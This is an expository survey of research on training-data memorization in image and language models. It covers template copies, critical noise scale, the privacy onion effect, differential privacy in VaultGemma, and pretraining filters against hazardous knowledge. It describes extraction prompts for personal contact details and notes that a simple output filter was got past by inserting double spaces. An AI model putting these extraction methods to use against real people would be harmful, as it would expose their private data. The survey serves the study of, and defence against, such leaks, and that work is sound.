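Stable Diffusion 2 produced copies of training images even though it was trained on deduplicated data. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that many were what he calls template verbatims, in which the model copies most of an image and varies one part. For example, a carpet shop may use the same photograph of a furnished room for every carpet it sells and change only the colour of the floor. Each complete image has few close duplicates, so deduplication leaves most of them in place, and the model trains on the same room repeatedly. Web pages built from one template have the same effect on language models.

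| Model | Deduplicated training data? | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

Webster writes that he found no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, but his results list four. He tested the last two models only on prompts that had already worked on Stable Diffusion 1, so their figures are probably too low.

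Webster used a shortcut to find these images, running a single denoising step and looking for sharp outputs. Most images are still blurry after one step, but a memorized image is already sharp because the caption alone determines which image the model produces, even when the noise contains no information about it.

### Looking for outliers

All these copies came from repeated material. To test whether a model would also reproduce unusual images that had no duplicates, Nasr and colleagues scored every training image by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours. They measured distance with CLIP, a network that represents images as lists of numbers and gives similar images similar numbers. They then tried to extract the images with the highest scores.

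The researchers recovered 3 of the 500 most atypical images from Imagen, all unique in the training data. They recovered none of the 10,000 atypical images they tried with Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. So a model can reproduce an outlier that has no duplicates, though Imagen may have trained on each of the three images several times. The study doesn't establish whether outliers are at greater risk than ordinary images, because it reports no matching test on ordinary images without duplicates.

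Membership inference gave a clearer pattern in small CIFAR-10 models. The training images easiest to detect all looked very unlike the rest of the dataset, and the hardest to detect all had duplicates, which mask the effect of any one copy. Nasr and colleagues also planted images of random noise, which resemble nothing else in the dataset. After only two insertions, some reached the highest exposure score the test allowed.

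Atypical images showed the clearest signs of having been used in training, while nearly all of the images the models copied were duplicated in the training data. However, these results came from different models and different tests, and they did not explain why the two kinds of image differed in this way.

### Why an exact denoiser copies

Part of the explanation lies in the training task. An exact denoiser, one that solves this task perfectly for its training set, estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images:

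estimate(x) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the noisy picture, xᵢ is a training image, ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between them and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose that a half-finished picture has a squared distance of 100 from image A and 104 from image B, and that everything else is much further away:

| Noise (σ) | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 48% |
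| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At high noise, the estimate is a blend of the two images. As the noise falls, the slightly closer image gets nearly all the weight, and the process ends with a copy of it unless the training set is astronomically large.

### When copying begins

How close a real model gets to this solution depends on its size, its training set and how long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues, whose face-generating models began to copy after about 300 training steps per image, also varied the width of the network, which determines its number of parameters. Doubling the width halved both the time to good pictures and the time to the first copies. Their scaling rules give these approximate figures:

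| Width (parameters) | Good pictures | Copying, 1,000 images | Copying, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (1 million) | 190,000 steps | 600,000 steps | 6 million steps |
| 32 (4 million) | 94,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 3 million steps |
| 64 (16 million) | 47,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 1.5 million steps |

The same rules imply that a model trained on about 300 images starts to copy its training images as soon as it can generate good images, regardless of its width.

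Larger training sets delay copying even when the model sees each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images the same number of times. Their explanation is that the exact solution has a smooth part, which would be much the same for any sample of faces, and a jagged part that depends on the particular images. Neural networks generally learn smooth functions first. With more images, the jagged part takes longer to learn, and beyond a certain number the network cannot represent it, so it never copies however long it trains.

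A mathematical analysis of a simplified network confirmed the two stages. The experiments used an older training algorithm than most image models use. On artificial data, the usual algorithm reached both stages in far fewer steps, so the step counts don't carry over to commercial models, though the order of events probably does.

These results treat the training set as a whole. They don't show which images a model copies first.

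### Common features first

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models memorize common examples before outliers. A model trains more on common features, so it might be expected to reproduce examples made up of them sooner. But outliers could also have come first, because they account for most of the remaining error once a model has learned the general patterns in its data, and further training might concentrate on them.

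One experiment trained diffusion models on artificial strings built from a hierarchy of rules. Each string starts as a single symbol. In each round, rules replace every symbol with two new ones, so after four rounds the string has 16. Each symbol has four alternative rules, which allows about 6.4 billion strings. The models trained on 20,000 of them, with no duplicates.

At one level of the hierarchy, some rules were more common than others. In one setting, the four alternatives had probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. If these probabilities apply in the second round, which replaces two symbols, a string that uses the most common rule twice is 16 times as probable as one that uses the least common rule twice. Every string appears exactly once, so "atypical" here means having a low probability under the rules.

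At regular points in training, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. On average, strings that were more probable under the rules appeared earlier. This held for two model sizes and for uneven rules at any level except the top one, where the order of appearance did not depend on probability.

Although no string was repeated, parts of strings were. There are 98,304 possible halves of eight symbols, and the training set contains 40,000 halves. With the probabilities above, any particular half built with the commonest rule occurs about 0.8 times on average, and one built with the rarest rule about 0.2 times. The models learned the parts first. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured this by comparing the share of generated halves that matched the training data with the share expected from a model that followed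 the rules without copying:

partial memorization = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If 60% of the generated halves match and the rules alone would give 20%, the score is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The scores rose well before any whole string appeared, and fastest for halves built with common rules. Around the time copying began, the models also produced too many common parts and too few rare ones. Removing duplicate examples would not have prevented this, just as it did not prevent Webster's templates.

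The finding also held for photographs. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10,000 small pictures of celebrities' faces, labelled for 40 attributes such as baldness or lipstick. They estimated how probable each face's combination of attributes was and found that the model copied faces with common combinations first. To identify copies, they used Bonnaire and colleagues' test, which requires a generated face to be three times as close to one training image as to any other. Typical faces probably have closer neighbours, which makes the test harder for them to pass, so the test is unlikely to have produced this result.

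A theoretical study from the same year seems to point the other way. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-layer denoising network and proved that it can minimize its error by storing shared statistics where training examples are plentiful and similar, and by storing the examples themselves where they are few and isolated. The training faces were visible in such a network's parameters when it was trained on five faces, but not when it was trained on 10,000. But these results concern what a network stores, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues observed what their models generated.

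### The critical noise scale

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measured both in the same models. Their test of storage needs no generated samples. They run the model on a training image as if it contained noise of level σ, then repeatedly feed the model's estimate of the clean image back in. The model keeps returning the image if it has stored it; otherwise, the output drifts towards something more generic. The critical noise scale is the highest σ at which the output stays within a set distance of the original.

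For an exact denoiser, a simple case shows what this depends on. Suppose that an image makes up a share θ of the training data, and that all the other data sit at a single point at distance d from it. At the image's own position, the two sides have these weights:

- the image: θ
- everything else: (1 − θ) × exp(−d² / 2σ²), or roughly exp(−d² / 2σ²) if θ is small

The denoiser holds on to the image as long as the image has more weight. The balance tips when θ = exp(−d² / 2σ²), which gives

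critical scale ≈ d / √(2 log(1/θ))

Copies of an image increase θ, which is inside a logarithm and a square root. Distance counts directly. For a training set of 10,000 images, the formula gives:

| Image | θ | Critical scale |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, distance 10 | 1/10,000 | 2.33 |
| Two copies, distance 10 | 1/5,000 | 2.42 |
| 32 copies, distance 10 | 1/312.5 | 2.95 |
| One copy, distance 20 | 1/10,000 | 4.66 |

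Doubling the number of copies raises the critical scale by 4%, while doubling the distance doubles it. It would take at least 1,000 copies to match the effect of doubling the distance. The formula is reliable only for such comparisons. For a share of 1/10,000, the true value is about 83% of the formula's value.

Real images have many neighbours at different distances, so López Amado and colleagues adjusted their measure of distance and calculated the exact denoiser's critical scale for 288 images. It rose by a factor of 1.95 with each doubling of distance and 1.06 with each doubling of the number of copies, very close to the theory's predictions. The corresponding factors for trained networks were larger, at 4.25 and 1.49. Extra copies matter more in a real network because each one also adds training on that image. The estimate for distance is less certain because the distances in the experiment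 varied by less than a factor of two.

### Planted duplicates and planted outliers

In one experiment, López Amado and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on all of CIFAR-10, with 64 of the images repeated between 2 and 800 times. A third of the images it generated were copies of these 64. Images with eight or more copies had median critical scales between 1.04 and 1.43, and going from 8 copies to 800 raised the critical scale by only 38%. The median was 0.142 for images that appeared once and 0.137 for images outside the training data, so an ordinary image that appeared once was almost impossible to tell from one the model wasn't trained on.

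The other experiment tested rare images. The researchers trained two models, each with about 26 million parameters, on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added pictures from four sources. From least to most atypical, these were further CIFAR-10 images, photographs of other kinds of objects from CIFAR-100, house numbers from street photographs, and coloured handwritten digits. Each model received different added pictures, with 1 to 32 copies of each. The researchers generated 100,000 pictures from each model and looked for copies. They also counted an added picture as detected if its critical scale was higher than that of 95% of pictures from the same source that neither model had seen.

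| Source of added pictures | Copies needed for generation | Copies needed for detection | Share detected among pictures never generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 8 | 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | About 8 | 8 | 22.0% |
| House numbers | About 8 | 4 | 48.6% |
| Coloured digits | About 8 | 1 | 88.2% |

The detection test would flag about 5% of pictures by chance. It flagged 8 of the 12 coloured digits with one copy and all 12 with two copies. Neither model generated any of these digits. The critical scale for the same digits was about three times as high in the model trained on them as in the other model, so the effect came from training and not from the pictures themselves.

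Two details weaken the result somewhat. López Amado and colleagues matched the added pictures to CIFAR-10 in contrast and amount of detail, but could not match the digits exactly. The distance limit they chose in advance was also so strict that it detected only the digits, so they picked a looser one after trying several. The results were stable over a wide range of looser limits. The comparison between the two models does not depend on the choice in the same way, because it applies the same limit to the same picture.

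A further test shows that a model can retain information about its training images even when it rarely copies them. Models trained on 500 images or fewer produced mostly copies, while a model trained on 2,000 produced only four copies in 50,000 pictures. Yet the critical scale still distinguished that model's training images from new ones about 90% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary training images, the copies disappeared and the critical scale no longer separated training images from new ones.

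### Retained or generated

The results of the two 2026 studies are compatible if distance from other data determines how easily a model retains an image, and probability mass determines how often the model generates it. An isolated image has no close neighbours to pull the denoiser away from it, so the model may be able to store it from a single copy. But generation starts from pure noise and is unlikely to arrive at an image that represents a tiny share of the data.

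Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded only what the model generated. If a model generates a particular string once in a million samples on average, the string has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000, however well the model has stored it. Strings made of common parts gain probability from other strings that share those parts, so they appear sooner. The model could have stored a rare string just as early without generating it.

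Even an exact denoiser would generate each picture only in proportion to its share of the data. In the experiment with planted outliers, it would have produced each single-copy picture about nine times in 100,000 samples. The trained models produced pictures that had one to four copies in the data at most 0.25 times on average. They had stored some of the digits, but far less firmly than an exact denoiser would, since the median critical scale of the single-copy digits was 18% of the exact denoiser's.

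This reconciliation is incomplete. If common features make an image easier to generate, the added CIFAR-10 pictures should have needed fewer copies than the digits, but pictures from all four sources needed about eight. The experiment doubled the number of copies at each step, so it could have missed a modest difference. The studies also define "atypical" differently. A bald man wearing lipstick has a rare combination of attributes, but the pixels in his photograph may differ no more from those in other photographs than anyone else's do. Neither team applied its measure to the other's data.

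Captions also change an image's share of the probability, which in the formula has the same effect as adding copies. If a caption fits only 10 of 10,000 images, then with that prompt each of the ten has a share of 1/10 instead of 1/10,000, as if the training set contained 1,000 copies of it. An unusual image often has an unusual caption, which may be why Imagen reproduced three outliers that had no duplicates. The small models in the planting experiments had no captions, so their threshold of eight copies may not apply to a model that takes prompts.

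López Amado and colleagues applied the critical scale to Stable Diffusion, using 70 fully copied images and 24 templates identified by Webster. They measured how much an image's own caption changed its critical scale at each point. This separated the copied images from 94 ordinary training images almost perfectly, though an existing test that uses only the caption did slightly better. Mapping the change also showed which part of a template the model had memorized. In one picture, the change was large across the room and close to zero on the patterned curtain, which varied between generations.

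The model was already known to generate all of these images. The study did not look for outliers that Stable Diffusion had memorized but not generated, which would have required a matching model trained without them. The evidence that a model can memorize an image from a single copy therefore comes from two small networks and about 11,500 training examples of 32 by 32 pixels. It is strongest for coloured digits that look nothing like the rest of the data.

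## From 2022: private details that appear once or a few times

A phone number on a personal web page is like an image with no duplicates or close neighbours, because nothing else in the data predicts it. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, give the typical example of a model trained on a page with John Doe's contact details. Someone who types "My name is John Doe and my phone number and address are" may get the real ones. A model that hadn't trained on that page would almost never guess the number, so one that gets it right has almost certainly memorized it.

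A correct email address is weaker evidence of memorization than a correct phone number because it is easier to guess. An office address is often a first name, a surname and the company's domain, so a model that has learned this pattern can construct one from a name. The owner may still object just as much to having it revealed.

Average extraction rates can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose a model has trained on the phone numbers of 100,000 people. It gives ten of the numbers a probability of one in thirteen each, like the number on the invented contact page, and the rest one in ten million each. A tester who checks 1,000 people at random has a 90% chance of missing all ten, and would probably report that the model reveals nothing. But someone who asks the model 29 times for one of those ten numbers has a 90% chance of getting it at least once.

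### How many details come out

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (March 2026) measures how many email addresses and phone numbers models can reproduce after one pass of training on the emails of the energy company Enron. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before an address or number. The table counts the details that a user would have at least a 50% chance of seeing in 10,000 tries, which requires a probability of about 0.007% per try.

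| Model | Email addresses, of 3,000 | Phone numbers, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model, 1.1 billion parameters | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion language model, 1.1 billion | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA, a diffusion language model, 8 billion | 179 | 23 |

The ordinary model revealed 7% of the email addresses but only 0.2% of the phone numbers, probably in part because addresses are easier to guess. Office emails repeat signatures and quote earlier messages, so many of these details probably occurred several times even in a single pass.

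Wei and colleagues planted the biographies themselves, so they knew how often each detail occurred. Each biography listed nine details, such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a random identity code. When a biography appeared 16 times among 100 billion training tokens, their 8-billion-parameter model identified a missing detail nearly every time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. So someone who already has part of a person's record can get more out of a model than someone who has only the name.

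Wei and colleagues also planted chats under random usernames and found that the same model's accuracy depended on the direction of the question. For chats with 64 copies, it chose the right username from ten options 34% of the time when given a description of the user. When given the username and asked for the description, it did little better than guessing.

### The privacy onion

If a few examples account for most of the risk, a developer could remove them and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, and measured each picture's exposure by how often a membership inference attack could tell whether it was in a network's half. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, which were mostly atypical or mislabelled, and repeated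 the experiment with the remaining 45,000.

The attack in this table is strict enough to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures from outside the training data:

| Pictures under attack | Training pictures correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed pictures, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the removal and retraining | 0.6% |

Removing the exposed pictures more than halved the attack's success rate, but the expected drop was fifteenfold. The drop was smaller because some pictures that had been safe were now exposed.

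Removing 5,000 random pictures made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Another possibility was that the removal might have freed capacity that the networks then used to memorize other pictures. To test this, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues replaced the removed pictures with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another dataset. These extreme outliers should have used up any spare capacity, but the newly exposed pictures stayed exposed.

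The effect was local. For ten of the pictures whose exposure had risen most, removing the 25 most influential other pictures produced more than half of the rise. In one case, removing ten pictures raised the attack's accuracy on an eleventh from 66% to 81%. This fits the long-tail theory. If a rare subpopulation has two examples, each makes the other easier to predict, and deleting one leaves the other as the only example of its kind.

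*The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility, and Fairness in Image Classification* (2024) repeated the test by removing three successive layers of outliers. Each removal exposed new examples, and accuracy also fell.

European law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Retraining a model without that data may expose someone else whose data had tested as safe. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit this by choosing which records to withdraw. However, their attack reveals only that a picture was in the training data and does not recover the picture.

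### Adding and removing email addresses

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, found similar effects for text that a model outputs. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia articles, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the modified articles. They then prompted the model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text and counted how many of the inserted addresses it output.

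In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ten models for three passes each, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on 20%, and so on. With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283. Every model was trained on the first 10% of addresses, but the last model revealed more than seven times as many of them as the first did, so adding other people's data was enough to raise the risk to the people in that first group.

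Part of this increase may not be memorization, because the count also includes addresses that match real ones by chance. A model trained on more addresses may write more of them, and some that it constructs from common names will happen to be real.

They also tested one model repeatedly during training. The model did not output some addresses when tested soon after seeing them, but did output them later. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the extracted addresses. Later text containing the same names seems to have caused this. When the researchers removed passages with matching names from the later text and repeated that stretch of training, the model output only 10 of 177 such addresses.

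When the researchers deleted every address that the model produced under greedy decoding and fine-tuned it again from the start, it produced others, a result known as an onion effect. After four rounds of this, the same prompts produced no addresses. Retraining on unchanged data also exposes some new addresses by chance, but it exposed fewer in all five comparison runs. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually probable under the original model, so a developer could find many of them in advance by checking probabilities as well as output.

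### Protections for a detail seen once

| Protection | Effect on a private detail that occurs once | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | None directly, because there is no second copy to remove | Leaves the detail in the data |
| Removing personal data before training | Complete, if the developer finds the detail | Can expose details that the developer missed |
| Output filter | Keeps the exact detail from users | Leaves the information in the model |
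| Differential privacy | Limits the detail's effect on the model, even if nobody knew it was private | Limits useful rare facts just as much |

Deduplication even made some pictures in the onion experiments easier to identify as training data, because the attack tests for one copy at a time and duplicates make each other harder to detect. But extra copies make it easier to detect whether a picture was in the data at all.

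Removing personal data works best for details with a standard format, such as email addresses. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues point out that some sensitive information may be missed, and that some uses, such as healthcare, may need personal data in the training set.

Output filters are easy to evade if they look only for exact matches. Neel and Chang describe an experiment in which changes as simple as putting two spaces between words got past one. Such a filter can also miss a phone number written in a different format. If the developer releases the model itself, anyone can run it without the filter.

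### How the guarantee works

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one with a particular example and one without it. For every possible outcome, it requires

P(outcome, with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, without it) + δ

The outcome can be any result of using the finished model, such as getting a phone number from a particular prompt. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the first part of the limit fails.

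If a person's data appear in k examples, the guarantee weakens to

P(outcome, with all k) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome, without them) + k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ

Suppose that ε is 2, that δ is negligible, and that a model trained without the contact page would produce the phone number once in ten million tries. The guarantee then sets these limits:

| Examples containing the number | e^(kε) | Highest probability allowed |
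|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.35 million |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 183,000 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 1 in 3,350 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 8 |
| 9 | 66 million | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the real probabilities may be far lower. Still, the guarantee is strong for a detail seen once but quickly becomes useless as the detail is repeated. A developer can avoid this by treating everything from one person as a single example. That works for messages from known users but is hard for web pages, where the same person's number may appear on several unrelated sites.

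### A privately trained language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee as an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each update averaged over about 518,000 sequences, so patterns shared by many of them could outweigh the added noise. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each time separately. For those documents, the limit is at best the one in the table's row for seven examples.

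In the *VaultGemma* announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can usually supply a fact that many sequences contain.

Consistent with this, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues detected no memorization, even approximate, in VaultGemma. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and compared its output with the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that occur at least five times in The Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a related model trained without differential privacy. The two results don't conflict, because a random sample from the 13 trillion training tokens would contain few such passages.

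Diwan and colleagues also prompted VaultGemma 200 times for the contact details of people with common first names, and two of the answers matched real people. They do not treat this as proof of memorization, since they could not check the training data. A plausible combination of name and employer will sometimes match a real person by chance.

The protection has a large cost in quality. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a short passage, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge:

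| Model | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private, from 2019 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna estimated that VaultGemma's overall quality matches that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe.

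### Rare facts

Differential privacy limits how much a single example can influence a model, whether that example contains a private phone number or the date of an obscure treaty. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects factual accuracy by asking models to write encyclopedia articles and checking each claim against Wikipedia. On recent science articles, 39.5% of the claims made by VaultGemma, a differentially private model, were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mix of data but is about twice as large. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predates the articles. VaultGemma wrote false statements rather than simply leaving out what it had failed to learn.

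In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, it didn't learn even those. At these settings, the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection to a fact repeated 60 times, so the noise can prevent far more memorization than the guarantee covers. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency and a very small training set, so these thresholds don't apply to a model like VaultGemma.

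### Rare groups

The long-tail theory predicts that private training will lose the most accuracy on rare groups. Feldman proves this for classifiers. If the rest of the data gives no clue to a singleton's label, a private classifier can get it right with a probability of at most

e^ε × (probability of guessing the label) + δ

If there are ten equally likely labels, ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the classifier can be right at most 16% of the time about a group with one training example. The limit rises to 27% with two examples and 74% with four. With five or more there is no limit, so a common group may lose no accuracy.

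In Feldman's earlier calculation, a cap on memorization corresponding to an ε of about 1.8 reduced accuracy more than twice as much for a small group as for a large one. A group can also lose more accuracy because its members are more varied, even if it is no smaller. With 50,000 examples in ten classes, the same cap lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when there are 5,000 subpopulations and by 3.1 when there are 25,000.

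Experiments support the prediction. Feldman cites a 2019 study by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who found that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others and raises error most on atypical examples. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern for text when they fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Differential privacy with an ε of 8 reduced the share of correct claims about AI topics, most of them new to the model, from 37.7% to 31.6%. On science topics, which the model's earlier training had partly covered, the share fell only from 56.1% to 53.5%. Knowledge from articles in its original training data did not change significantly.

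### Reducing the loss

Developers can therefore reduce the drawbacks of private training by first training a model on general data without privacy protection, then fine-tuning it privately on sensitive records. In the experiment with invented facts, a pretrained GPT-2 needed fewer repetitions than one that started from random parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues object that this approach protects only the fine-tuning records. The general data usually come from the web and also contain private details.

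Better training settings also help. Sinha and McKenna found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual, and they expect further research to narrow the gap in quality. However, Ramesh and colleagues found that a method that adapts the amount of noise during training did not improve factual accuracy. Even with perfect tuning, the guarantee still limits how much a model can learn about a fact that appears in one example.

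Feldman suggests setting a weaker privacy level for the groups that lose the most accuracy, if the benefit to them justifies the added risk. But a model is also most likely to memorize these groups' data.

Collecting data from more members of a rare group avoids that trade-off. In Feldman's formula, each additional example relaxes the limit on accuracy for the whole group, while the privacy guarantee for each person stays the same. The extra data helps a model learn what members of the group have in common, such as a dialect or the symptoms of a rare disease, but not a fact about only one of them, such as a phone number.

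## From 2023: rare hazardous knowledge in pretraining data

Suppose a web-scale dataset contains a few documents about dangerous work with pathogens. A model trained on it might recite one of them, or it might learn the content well enough to explain it in other words and apply it to a user's questions. The second is usually more dangerous, because a user who must type the opening of a document to make the model recite it probably already has the document.

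Tests of verbatim recall measure only recitation, so they could miss the personal details that Wei and colleagues' models learned from reworded biographies. Such tests can also overstate how well a model can use a fact. The 2026 study *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found that models trained repeatedly on one sentence stating a fact did worse on questions that required them to apply it than models trained on restatements of the fact and questions about it.

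### How many documents a fact needs

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how well models answer quiz questions about common and rare facts. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the rare facts, so the questions about rare facts were not simply harder.

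To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers removed those relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the dataset, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because a model trained on the full data already got most of those wrong.

Their counts overstate how often a model is exposed to a fact. When they checked 300 of the relevant documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, a 2026 study of models with 360 million parameters, found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, just as verbatim recall grows with the number of copies. Accuracy rose fastest up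 to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

Larger models learn more from few documents, but the BLOOM family improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate assumes that only size changes.

A different design can help much more. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the elements mentioned least in the training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% when they added about 10% more parameters, drawn from a large bank in which each block trains only on documents about similar topics. They believe the ordinary model failed because training on unrelated documents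 made it forget. Developers therefore cannot assume that a hazardous fact is safe just because it is too rare for current models to learn.

### Copies and independent accounts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented passages to the training data of OLMo models. Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, and some in ten different wordings. Each exposure made the facts more probable, even in sentences the model had not seen, but the gain then faded. Identical copies produced larger gains but faster forgetting, so the two kinds of repetition ended at a similar level. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one.

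A model may retain nothing usable from a single exposure to a fact. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) repeated the comparison with models from different stages of pretraining. In its single-exposure test, models from the final stage assigned the new facts a lower probability at the end of the experiment than at the start.

Rewording a document changes less than writing a new account of the same subject. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, collected 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and had a language model write textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about them. They then resumed the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model, with the same number of tokens about each subject in every version. The table gives its accuracy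 on multiple-choice questions:

| Text added to training | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from the document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new accounts | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New accounts only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Repeating the original raised accuracy on inferences by less than one percentage point, while the new accounts alone raised it by almost ten. In related experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the new accounts, and the benefit grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters. But size does not make up for a complete lack of variety. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), small networks failed to recall a fact in new contexts when training had shown it in too few contexts, no matter how many layers they had.

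Deduplication therefore does little to stop a model from learning usable knowledge. It removes the copies that lead to recitation but leaves independent accounts of the same subject, which large models learn from best.

### Removing a subject before training

Several teams have filtered pretraining data to try to keep models from learning hazardous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could be misused. They measured the effect with public questions about related knowledge that is not itself dangerous.

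Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which had about 6,000 entries according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored many of them, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazard-related questions when they had to rate each answer separately. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not drop.

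Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost a third of its already small advantage over guessing. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the data they removed.

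Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. The resulting 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For a filter that removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Compared with an unfiltered model, it did slightly worse on biology and about the same on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering were more effective for larger models.

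### Bringing the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of hazard-related text, and their filtered models still resisted relearning the knowledge. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such method but had no effect on the filtered models.

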